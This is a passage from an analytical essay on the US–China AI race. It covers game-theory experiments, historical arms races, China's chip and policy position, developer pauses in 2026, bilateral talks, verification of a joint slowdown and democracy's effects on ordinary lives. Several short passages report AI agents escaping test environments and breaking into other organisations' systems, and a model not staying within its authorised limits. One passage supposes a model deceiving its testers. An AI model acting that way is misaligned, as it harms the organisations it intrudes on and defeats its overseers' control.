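The opponent's behaviour mattered more. In a later analysis of 2,888 choices by 338 people, the odds of choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just chosen it. People who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it more often afterwards. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people less safe, is weaker. After both players chose Safe, those further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe in the next round. But this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another, and the trend reversed after a player's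 own Unsafe choice.

These findings are exploratory, because Fernández Domingos and Han looked for them after their main predictions failed. They suggest that many people copy restraint as well as recklessness, which fits a stag hunt better than a race that nobody can leave. They also cast doubt on predictions based on calculation alone. According to Pham and colleagues, a theoretical model with its standard settings predicts Unsafe choices 98% of the time when the maximum risk is 60%, and 2% of the time when it is 90%. People's choices hardly changed between the two risk levels. Fernández Domingos and Han matched people's behaviour more closely only by adding a lot of randomness to the model.

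The setback in this game hurts only the winner. A company that risks its own product is in a similar position, but losing control of a superintelligence would harm everyone. The experiment is therefore better evidence about ordinary corner-cutting than about the fear of catastrophe that the stag hunt depends on.

Language models differ widely when they play the same game. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and between 73% and 83% for three Gemini models. Each model also behaved more uniformly than the human players.

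It is unclear how well such models understand the game. Pham and colleagues found that a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but could work out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. In a separate test, its play changed when they replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with arbitrary letters. They did not give the larger models the same test, so those models' choices may or may not reflect a better grasp of the game.

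In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 language models on 1,535 written scenarios, including one in which a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons. On average, the models chose restraint in 47% of prisoner's dilemmas and 57% of stag hunts. Claude 4.5 Opus chose it in 98% and 70%, respectively, and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2% and 20%. Several models were less restrained in stag hunts than in prisoner's dilemmas, although restraint is easier to sustain in a stag hunt. Changing the rules of the games raised the share of socially beneficial choices by up to 31%, and adding a mediator worked best. A government that asked language models whether to race could get opposite answers from different products, so these results are poor evidence that racing is the only rational choice.

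### What the models leave out

The formal models simplify in ways that could favour either side. Roussel and colleagues model only two countries, and expect that adding more would leave less room for a pause. They also leave out the option of continuing development with stronger precautions, which resembles pacing and might suit governments that would never agree to stop. Their game ends when one country builds superintelligence, but the other could still build its own, as Gwern expects, and then lose control of it.

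Because these models give each country a single choice between racing and pausing, they also leave out the steps by which a race might turn into a war. None of them includes the possibility that a country steals its rival's AI or bombs its data centres, though either would change the payoffs.

Treating a country as one player with one set of payoffs is perhaps the largest simplification. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president is also playing a game against the other party, with an election every four years. A president might believe that both countries would be better off pausing, but expect to lose votes to an opponent who promised to win the race. The two governments could then be in a stag hunt while politicians within one of them were in a prisoner's dilemma, and trust between Washington and Beijing would not be enough to stop the race.

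## Are the rivals racing, and what happens when one holds back?

Premise 1 is that rivals will build AGI whatever we do, and premise 2 is that they will lead if we hold back. American governments made similar claims about rivals during the Second World War and the Cold War, and historians now know what those rivals were doing.

### Two mistaken fears and a secret programme

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. In a letter dated 2 August 1939, Albert Einstein warned President Franklin Roosevelt that the discovery could lead to extremely powerful bombs, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. The fear was reasonable, since Germany had some of the world's best physicists and its army was soon paying them to study uranium. But early in 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and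 that June the armaments minister, Albert Speer, decided against a large-scale effort to build one. The US Army created the Manhattan Project two months later.

American officials had no firm evidence of this until November 1944. A mission following the Allied armies through Europe then found papers in Strasbourg that convinced its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project the next month because he had joined it only to deter Hitler. Almost all of his colleagues stayed, even though fear of a German bomb had started the project. The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, three months after Germany surrendered.

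The "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead over the United States in intercontinental missiles, rested on a mistaken estimate. In 1958, the year after Sputnik, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 of these missiles by about 1962. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. President Dwight Eisenhower doubted that it existed but would not publish the secret photographs that supported him. Spy satellites began returning film in August 1960, and by September 1961 American intelligence had cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was probably four, and the United States already had more. The United States kept building anyway and had 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967. The Soviet Union also built a large force in the 1960s, so the two countries were now in a race that had been largely imaginary in 1960.

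With biological weapons, the rival really was cheating. President Richard Nixon ended the American programme in November 1969, before any treaty required it. In April 1972, the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons but provided for no inspections. Within about two years, the Soviet government had set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox weapons. The whole secret programme employed tens of thousands of people.

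For years, Western governments had only hints of the Soviet biological weapons programme. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned of the programme for certain when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in October 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

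This case counts against the critics of racing, who expect one country's restraint to make its rival less likely to build. American restraint was genuine, but Ken Alibek, who became deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon's announcement. The United States had given them no way to check it. But the Soviet lead in biological weapons brought no visible advantage over a country that still had nuclear weapons. A secret lead in AI could matter much more if Brose is right that such leads grow.

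These cases are too few to show how often fears of a rival come true. They show that a government can be wrong for years in either direction, and that learning the truth may not stop a programme already under way.

### How far behind China is

China is certainly building advanced AI. It is less clear whether its government is hurrying towards AGI, and whether it would hurry if the United States slowed down.

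Private investment in AI came to $285.9 billion in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China. Even with a high estimate of $56 billion for direct spending by the Chinese government, China's total is less than a quarter of American private investment alone. These figures exclude what large companies such as Alibaba and Google spend on AI from their own profits.

The gap in chips is also wide. US Treasury Secretary Bessent said Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He wants to show that American policy is working, but Chinese companies have also complained of chip shortages. China may have the advantage in electricity and industrial capacity, the two things that Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, expect to eventually limit AI progress. They point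 to how quickly China is adding power stations.

Chinese models are much closer to American ones than the difference in spending would suggest. Anthropic estimated in May that the American lead was several months or more, while The Cipher Brief put it at two to three months. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 in late September on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability. Xiaomi reported 46.3 for its own MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which it placed ahead of other Chinese open-weight models. Nobody can convert these scores directly into a lead in months. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) describes Chinese models as often cheaper than the leading American ones and, by some measures, just as capable.

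All of these comparisons use released models. American companies may have better unreleased models, in which case the real gap is larger than it looks.

### Chips that China hardly buys

Bessent said in November that there had been a "paucity of orders" for the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip and the best that Chinese companies can buy under an American licence. Reports earlier in the year said that the Chinese government was turning the chip away even though Washington had lifted its ban. A country trying to catch up as fast as it could would be expected to buy every good chip available. Bessent's explanation was that China was trying to build its own supply.

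This choice suggests that Beijing expects a long contest, in which making its own chips is worth some lost time now. The government's published plans also emphasize using AI more than reaching AGI. The "AI Plus" plan, issued by China's State Council in August 2025, aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030. China has accepted other drawbacks too. Its courts have protected some workers from replacement by AI, and Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026) reports that Beijing has proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools capable of hacking.

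But Chinese companies have been less patient than their government. Jensen Huang of Nvidia told Congress on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were getting computers with his company's chips into China. Chinese companies had also been renting top-end chips abroad. If they could get better hardware in these ways, refusing the H200 set China back less than it seems. The United States restricted this renting on 16 November, and according to Anews the new limits have reportedly slowed some Chinese models, which suggests the companies had been trying to go faster.

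Eddie Wu, who runs Alibaba, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that superintelligence was the goal. Alibaba is now training the next version of Qwen, its main model, on its own chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's. It therefore looks as if China's companies are racing as hard as they can while its government has mixed priorities. Premise 1 is right that Chinese AI development would continue if the United States paused, but there is much weaker evidence that it would continue at the same speed and towards the same goal.

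### Whether the Party would fear its own AI

Victor Shih, a political scientist who studies China's leaders, argued on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that the Communist Party would see an AI it could not control as a threat to its rule. The Party does not tolerate rival centres of power, and a superintelligence would be a very strong one. It also has officials throughout the ministries and companies who could watch for signs of trouble. On this view, the Party's desire to keep power makes it more likely to stop development before it loses control.

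Chinese leaders' statements fit part of this argument. Xi Jinping told Donald Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should make sure AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). But Chen Yixin, a senior security official, warned in a September essay that AI in the hands of hostile forces could endanger China's political system, ideology and critical infrastructure, The Korea Times reports. If the Party fears foreign AI more than its own, it has a reason to develop AI faster.

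The Party might also want control over AI and fail to get it. Officials in authoritarian states often hide bad news from their superiors, as Soviet officials did after the Chernobyl disaster. An American engineer who noticed that a model was deceiving its testers could go to a newspaper, but an engineer in Shanghai would have to report it privately and hope that someone acted, because the state might punish her for telling the public. The Party's wish to keep power could even lead it to take the risk, if it decided that the most capable AI was also the best tool for enforcing loyalty. Shih's argument makes Chinese restraint more plausible than Bessent's flat "China won't pause" suggests, but nobody has yet seen the Party stop a promising model because it might escape control.

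### Does American speed also speed up China?

If Chinese developers learn much of what they know from American models, Chinese progress depends partly on American progress. Arbel and Tokson describe several ways this happens. Google researchers published the transformer, the basis of today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Chinese companies can read the same papers. They can also build on open-weight models, as DeepSeek did when it made smaller versions of its R1 model from Meta's Llama, or train their own models on an American model's answers. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

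A company can also help its rivals by succeeding. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but competitors now knew that the approach worked and was worth funding. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which did the same kind of reasoning.

Arbel and Tokson conclude that racing ahead often brings competitors along instead of leaving them behind. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Chinese developers gain 6 points a year on some scale of capability through their own work, plus half the current gap each year by copying. If American developers gain 10 points a year, the gap settles at 8 points, because copying then adds 4 points a year and both sides gain 10.

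| American gain per year | Chinese gain per year, once the gap settles | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 8 points | 4 points (6 months) |
| 10 points | 10 points | 8 points (about 10 months) |
| 14 points | 14 points | 16 points (about 14 months) |

In this model, going faster lengthens the American lead, so premise 2 is partly right. But it eventually speeds China up by just as much, and both countries reach any dangerous level of capability sooner. If the United States slowed from 10 points a year to 8, it would keep a smaller lead. If it stopped, China would catch up and then pull ahead at 6 points a year. Holding back is therefore risky mainly when the United States slows below the pace China can sustain on its own.

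In the model, the lead can also grow without American developers speeding up. If better security halved the rate of copying, the lead would grow to 16 points while American developers still gained only 10 a year. This supports Anthropic's wish to stop distillation.

Nobody has measured how much of China's progress comes from copying, but there are reasons to think the share is limited. American companies also learn from Chinese ones. Meta reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had built R1. Chip shortages have pushed Chinese developers to find more efficient methods, and a company that only copied could hardly overtake the model it copied from. Arbel and Tokson themselves name two technologies in which the leaders have stayed ahead for decades: stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips with extreme ultraviolet light. Both depend on factories and skills,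 which rivals can't download. To the extent that AI depends on chips, an American lead in AI could last for the same reason.

### When companies held back

Anthropic acted on its fear of less careful rivals when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. Its earlier policy committed it to pause if its safety measures were not good enough for the model it was training. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company will no longer pause if it lacks a significant lead over competitors.

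No competitor had taken advantage of a pause by Anthropic, because the situation Anthropic feared had not yet arisen. The change shows how strongly a developer can feel competitive pressure, but not whether rivals would have pulled ahead. It also removed the clearest promise that other companies could have matched.

A better test came that summer, when AI agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The two companies held back at about the same time, although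 neither made its pause depend on the other's.

OpenAI lost little by pausing. It started releasing its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, six days after the delayed run began. Other developers kept working and releasing models during the pause, but they had prepared those releases before they could have known about it.

In late September OpenAI went further and paused the training of its latest models until it was confident of better safeguards, Associated Press reported. It also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This time OpenAI's rivals had a chance to gain ground. Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, at first with restricted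 access. Neither company waited for OpenAI, but each must have been preparing its model for months, so the launches do not show that either sped up to take advantage of OpenAI's absence.

Rivals did match each other's restraint to some extent later in the autumn. Anthropic delayed the main training of its next flagship by at least six weeks, as UA.News reported. Six companies then agreed with the White House on deadlines for the voluntary safety accord they had signed in September. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to hire an outside auditor and form an internal monitoring team by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. The accord applies to all six, so no signatory falls behind the others by keeping it, but it does not limit how fast they may build.

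These episodes are evidence against the claim that a company cannot hold back unless everyone else does. OpenAI held back twice, and Anthropic did so without waiting for an agreement. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's result for high levels of risk. But the pauses were short or covered only part of each company's work, and each followed a failure that had embarrassed the company or alarmed its staff. They provide little evidence about whether a company could stop for a year while its competitors carried on, which is closer to what a serious slowdown might require.

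### How the pacing proposal went down

Amodei published his call for pacing on 12 September 2026. Other American developers were divided. Altman agreed with him, while Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry did not need a general slowdown and pointed to Meta's decision to delay a model over safety, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Trump rejected a slowdown because it might let China overtake the United States.

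Beijing rejected the essay for nearly the opposite reason. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said on the Monday that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt efforts to govern AI globally. The Korea Times also quotes the state-run *Global Times*, which called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China.

The essay gave Beijing grounds for this reading. Amodei wanted China's cooperation on pacing, but *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) notes that Amodei also asked Washington for tighter chip controls. Chinese officials read his offer to slow down together alongside a plan to force China to slow down, and they responded to the chip controls rather than the offer.

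Washington then adopted the half of Amodei's proposal that Beijing disliked most. Its rule of 16 November restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the National Security Council wrote the rule with the Treasury, the department Bessent heads, while he was leading the American side of the AI talks. China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed it, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The American government has not adopted the other half of the proposal, pacing, so a Chinese official who suspected in September that "pacing" meant holding China back would have seen little since then to change his mind.

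### The talks of 2026

Even so, American officials had begun discussing guardrails for the most powerful models with China by May. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that Bessent did not think the talks would be happening if China were leading. Anthropic takes the same view of leverage, but Bessent is an official with a stake in it. A leader may find it easier to talk, but China's own fear of accidents could equally be among its reasons for taking part.

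China and the United States held their first formal AI dialogue in the United States in September, as part of a round of trade talks, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two sides agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) says the dialogue would cover both risks and benefits. The channel recalls the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, but *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that neither side had said what kind of incident would justify using it.

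Bessent also said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The next round of the dialogue was set for 27 November, according to a Chinese-language report, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

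Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In public, Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi wanted AI kept under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Trump's position was unclear, though. He told the leaders' summit there that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, but then said that he and Xi both wanted regulations (Fox News, cited by Mint).

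The most specific result came out a day later, when Bessent told the television channel CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. He said no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The American broadcaster VOA notes that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Xinhua's account includes Xi's general remark about human control but nothing about military decisions, so the only evidence for the military agreement is an American official's description of it.

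The meaning of Trump and Xi's promise to keep humans in charge of military AI is also unclear. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or could approve a whole operation once and leave the rest to machines. If an officer authorised an attack on a naval base, and AI then chose 300 targets and fired at them within ten minutes, a human would have been involved, but hardly in the way most people would expect. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. An army worried about being slower than its rival might interpret the promise as loosely as it could. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither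 government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

The understanding has a precedent. In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The principle survived a change of American president and a bitter dispute over chips, and Bessent's version covers many more operations. If both armies kept to it, a war that no government had chosen would be less likely. But Bessent stressed that it had "nothing to do with competition", and none of the agreements so far limits how capable either country's AI may become.

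On 4 December Guo warned the United States against building a "technological iron curtain". Trump and Xi were expected to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami. The talks show that the two governments can discuss shared dangers despite their rivalry. But the talks have not yet tested premise 1, because neither government has offered to slow down if the other does.

### Checking a joint slowdown

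If such an offer came, its value would depend on whether each side could see what the other was doing, because monitoring makes large violations hard to hide even when it doesn't prevent them. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union broke it on a vast scale. In May 1972, a month after that treaty opened for signature, the United States and the Soviet Union signed agreements limiting missiles and missile defences, which each side could check by satellite. The Soviet Union later breached the agreement on missile defences by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk. American satellites found the radar in 1983, and Moscow conceded the breach in 1989.

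AI lies somewhere between missiles and germs. A large data centre is easy to see from space and uses as much electricity as a city. What it is doing is invisible from outside, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. A joint slowdown would therefore need several kinds of check:

- Each government would have to declare its large stocks of advanced chips, and inspectors would compare the declarations with factories' output and with the power that data centres use.
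- Inspectors or tamper-proof devices would have to confirm what the chips were doing. Developers could keep logs of their training runs, and inspectors could repeat small parts of a run to see whether the logs were true.
- Both sides would need to agree on what they were limiting, such as the compute used for one model or the use of AI to build better AI.
- Employees would need a safe way to report violations, since a defector revealed more about Biopreparat than satellites had.

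Each of these checks has a weakness. Because of smuggling, nobody has a full list of the advanced chips in China. The American controls that slow China down today may also make a later agreement harder to verify, because inspectors could trace chips that Nvidia had sold legally to Chinese buyers but would depend on Chinese records for chips made by Huawei or Alibaba. Inspectors would also have to enter sites that hold valuable secrets, and both governments would suspect them of spying. Better algorithms would let developers do more with fewer chips, so any limit on compute would have to fall over time.

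The checks would only need to catch serious violations in time. Suppose both countries agree to halve the speed of development, but one secretly continues at full speed. It gains half a year of normal progress for every year it goes undetected. If inspectors find the cheating within three months, it has gained at most about six weeks. In a lasting contest, the other side could recover by speeding up again. But in a fast takeoff, six weeks might be enough to win, so an agreement would need to have inspectors on site all the time or begin well before either country came close to a takeoff.

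## Does the owner's political system change ordinary lives?

If a Chinese company built AGI first, a nurse in Ohio would still live in Ohio, but in a world where China was stronger. How much she lost would depend on how much a political system matters to the people who live under it, and on how far a Chinese lead would change hers. People who defend premise 3, that a rival's lead would be worse for us than our own, usually describe life under the Chinese Communist Party rather than life in America after a Chinese lead.

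A delivery driver in Chengdu will live under the Chinese Communist Party whichever country wins the AI race, unless defeat brings the Party down. A translator in Nairobi would have to deal with a foreign winner either way.

### Growth, child deaths and famine

*Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) estimates what happens to a country's income when it becomes a democracy. It uses data on 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, which include 122 changes to democracy and 71 changes back. Countries tend to become democracies just after their economies have shrunk, which would make a simple before-and-after comparison misleading. The paper therefore compares each new democracy with undemocratic countries whose GDP had followed a similar path.

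"Democracy Does Cause Growth" found that a country that became a democracy had about 20% more GDP per person 25 years later than it would otherwise have had. Two other methods gave estimates of 20 to 25%. One of them used the tendency of democracy to spread through a region in waves, which means that events in neighbouring countries help to explain when a country becomes democratic.

A 20% gain in GDP per person over 25 years adds about 0.7 percentage points to growth each year. This is worth having, but GDP per person is an average, so it can rise without a given worker's pay rising. Democracies in the study seem to have grown faster partly because they invested more and provided better schooling and health care, though the evidence for these causes is weaker than the evidence for the faster growth.

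Research on child deaths is more divided. Masayuki Kudamatsu's *Has Democratization Reduced Infant Mortality in Sub-Saharan Africa?* (2012) compared babies born to the same mothers before and after their countries became democracies. The share who died in their first year fell by roughly one percentage point, from an average of about ten percent. But Michael Ross's *Is Democracy Good for the Poor?* (2006) found little effect on child mortality worldwide. Earlier studies had left out many dictatorships, including some with good health records, for lack of data. Ross found that democracies spent more on health and education, but that people on middle and high incomes seemed to get most of the benefit.

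The contrast is starkest in famines. The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no famine had ever occurred in a working democracy. Governments can usually prevent famine at modest cost, and a government that faces elections and a free press has strong reasons to do so. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials reported harvests that did not exist, the state took grain based on these reports, and no newspaper could print that people were starving. Tens of millions died between 1959 and 1961. India has had no famine on that scale since independence in 1947.

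Sen also knew that this comparison leaves out deaths outside famines. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), he and Jean Drèze calculated that India's ordinary death rate was so much higher than China's that it led to more extra deaths every eight years than China's entire famine. Indian voters and journalists could force the government to act on a sudden disaster, but they had much less success with everyday hunger and disease. This suggests that democracy's main value to the nurse in Ohio may be protection against rare, enormous mistakes, which a comparison of ordinary years would miss.

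### Surveillance and detention

In Xinjiang, the Chinese state has used its power against a minority with few means of resisting. Researchers estimate that the authorities held a million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims in camps from 2017. Police fed data from checkpoints, phones and home visits into a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which flagged people for investigation. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the system's police app in 2019 and found that it treated using too much electricity as suspicious. According to a leaked official bulletin, the system flagged about 24,000 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017, and officials sent more than 15,000 of them to the camps. The United Nations human rights office concluded in 2022 that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity.

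Democracies also use such tools on people with few political rights. Axios reported in March 2025 that the US State Department would use AI to search foreign students' social media accounts so it could cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. That September, a federal judge ruled that the government's campaign to deport foreign students and academics for pro-Palestinian speech violated the Constitution. Such rulings can be slow and can be appealed, but a Uyghur detained in 2017 had no independent court to turn to.

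Xinjiang is an extreme case, so it is weak evidence of how AI affects political control in the rest of China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied the whole country by combining records of local unrest with government purchases of facial-recognition AI. The data covered 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*.

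Local police bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest, and most of the increase came within three months. It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced unrest, because the places that buy the most are also the places where officials expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore studied weather that makes protests more likely, since officials cannot control it. Such weather led to less unrest in areas whose police had already bought a lot of this AI than in areas where they had bought little. AI bought by other parts of local government, such as for traffic or the environment, had no such effect, which suggests that the police systems made the difference.

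Police agencies that bought more of the technology later hired fewer officers, and a larger share of those hires had skilled desk jobs. This is early evidence for Amodei's fear that AI will replace the people who enforce a dictator's orders, although it shows machines taking over only some of the surveillance, not the arrests.

Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. Their study covers older facial-recognition systems, which are far less capable than the AI Amodei describes. A government that can prevent protest more easily has less reason to listen to the driver in Chengdu. A stronger Chinese AI industry would harm him in this way even if China won the race.

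### Prosperity without elections

The Party that governed China during the famine also governed during a large fall in poverty. According to a 2022 study by the World Bank and a Chinese government research centre, the number of people in China living on less than $1.90 a day fell by close to 800 million in about 40 years, roughly three-quarters of the worldwide reduction. The Party changed its policies after Mao Zedong's death, so a country's political system does not determine how well its people live.

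Life expectancy was about 79 years in both China and the United States in 2024, although American GDP per person was roughly six times as high at market exchange rates. Most Americans still have much larger incomes than most people in China. But an undemocratic government can provide some of the things people value most, such as a long life, and a democracy's greater wealth doesn't always help its people live longer.

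American democracy may also respond less to ordinary voters than its supporters assume. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters had asked the public about between 1981 and 2002. They compared what the government did with what middle-income people, affluent people (those near the top tenth of incomes) and interest groups wanted. After accounting for the other two groups, they found that the preferences of middle-income people had almost no separate effect. The government adopted about 18% of the changes that about one in five affluent people supported, and about 45% of those that four in five supported.

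Critics reply that middle-income and affluent people seldom disagreed. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reanalyzed the same data in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) and found that majorities of both groups wanted the same result in about 90% of cases. In the 185 cases where they differed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle-income group 47%. On this evidence, middle-income people usually get the policies they want, though often because the affluent want them too.

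The two findings are compatible. A voter who wants the same policies as richer people is safe only while they agree. A tax on AI profits, for example, could set people who live on wages against people who live on shares. The data also cannot show how much influence billionaires have, because the affluent people in the study were well-paid professionals rather than owners of large companies.

Ratings of American democracy have fallen too. Freedom House, an American organisation that scores political rights and civil liberties out of 100, gave the United States 94 in 2010 and 84 for 2024, when China scored 9. Bright Line Watch regularly asks several hundred political scientists to rate American democracy on a similar scale. Their average rating fell from 67 after the November 2024 election to 55 the following February, soon after Trump returned to office. Both scales depend on experts' judgement,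 and the gap with China remains very wide. But if the reason for wanting an American lead is that America is democratic, the case depends on how democratic the country will be when it holds that lead.

### Chinese workers replaced by AI

Chinese workers may have stronger legal job protections than Americans. Courts and arbitrators in several Chinese cities have ruled in favour of people who lost their jobs to AI.

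One was a man named Zhou, who joined a technology company in Hangzhou in November 2022 to check language models' answers to users. The models later took over his work. Xinhua's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* reports that the company offered Zhou a lower position that cut his monthly pay from 25,000 to 15,000 yuan (about $3,600 to $2,200). He refused, and the company dismissed him and offered him 311,695 yuan, roughly a year's salary. Zhou asked for more and won at arbitration. The company then lost in two courts, the second in April 2026.

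China's Labour Contract Law lets an employer end a contract after a "major change in the objective circumstances". The Hangzhou court held that replacing Zhou with AI was not such a change. KIOS's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026), a report from the American broadcaster NPR, quotes the court's finding that the company had not cited any downsizing or trouble in its business. The court also considered the new job an unreasonable offer because the pay cut was too large.

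In an earlier case in Beijing, a man had collected map data by hand since 2009. His employer switched to automated collection in 2024 and abolished his department. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), the arbitrators and two courts rejected the dismissal. They reasoned that a major change must be something an employer could neither foresee nor control, such as a natural disaster, whereas this employer had chosen to adopt AI and should bear the risk. In Guangzhou, a company paid a graphic designer named Wei 41,000 yuan when AI took over his work, and a court ordered it to pay 35,000 more, according to WXXI News' *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026).

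These rulings make replacing workers more expensive but do not forbid it. Wei received about $11,200 in total and did not get his job back. Taylor Wessing notes that a different part of the law, Article 41, allows redundancies because of "major technological innovation", and that employers and workers can also agree to end a contract. A company that consults its staff first and chooses the right article may still be able to replace them.

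The rulings also do not strictly bind other courts. The Star's *China wants AI to flourish, but not at the expense of jobs* (2026), a New York Times article, reports that Zhou's case received a special designation as a model for later ones. But Supreme People's Court Monitor's *2025 Year-End Supreme People's Court Typical Cases* explains that the only published cases Chinese judges treat as binding in practice are "guiding cases" approved by the Supreme People's Court. "Typical cases" guide lower courts and signal official policy. The Hangzhou court published Zhou's case as a typical case, which is unlikely to carry more weight than one from the Supreme People's Court.

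Eli Friedman, who studies Chinese labour at Cornell University, told WXXI News that the Chinese state lacks the capacity to enforce its labour laws rigorously and has little interest in doing so. A worker who wins a labour dispute may also struggle to find another job, especially in the technology industry, where employers consider 35 old.

The government followed the rulings with national guidelines in October 2026. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) lists 18 tasks, including training, better social security for people in flexible work and early warning of job losses. Under the guidelines, companies that introduce AI on a large scale should set up an "unemployment buffer period", in which they warn workers and help them retrain or move to other jobs. But the guidelines only encourage companies to do this, according to Rai's *What's inside China's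 18-point plan to protect workers from AI job losses?* (2026). The guidelines also call for assessing the effect on jobs before some AI projects go ahead.

Most American workers have no comparable claim. Unless a contract or union agreement protects them, their employer can generally dismiss them at any time for any lawful reason. Federal law requires larger companies to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs but does not require severance pay.

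China's leaders have political reasons for this policy. Youth unemployment is about 17%, and more than 200 million people do insecure gig work. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told The Star that the Chinese government pays close attention to what people say online and feels it needs to respond. So Chinese workers have some influence even without a vote, because officials fear discontent. But they cannot form independent unions or remove a government that changes its mind. The findings on facial recognition also suggest that better AI will reduce the fear that makes officials responsive.

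### What defeat has meant

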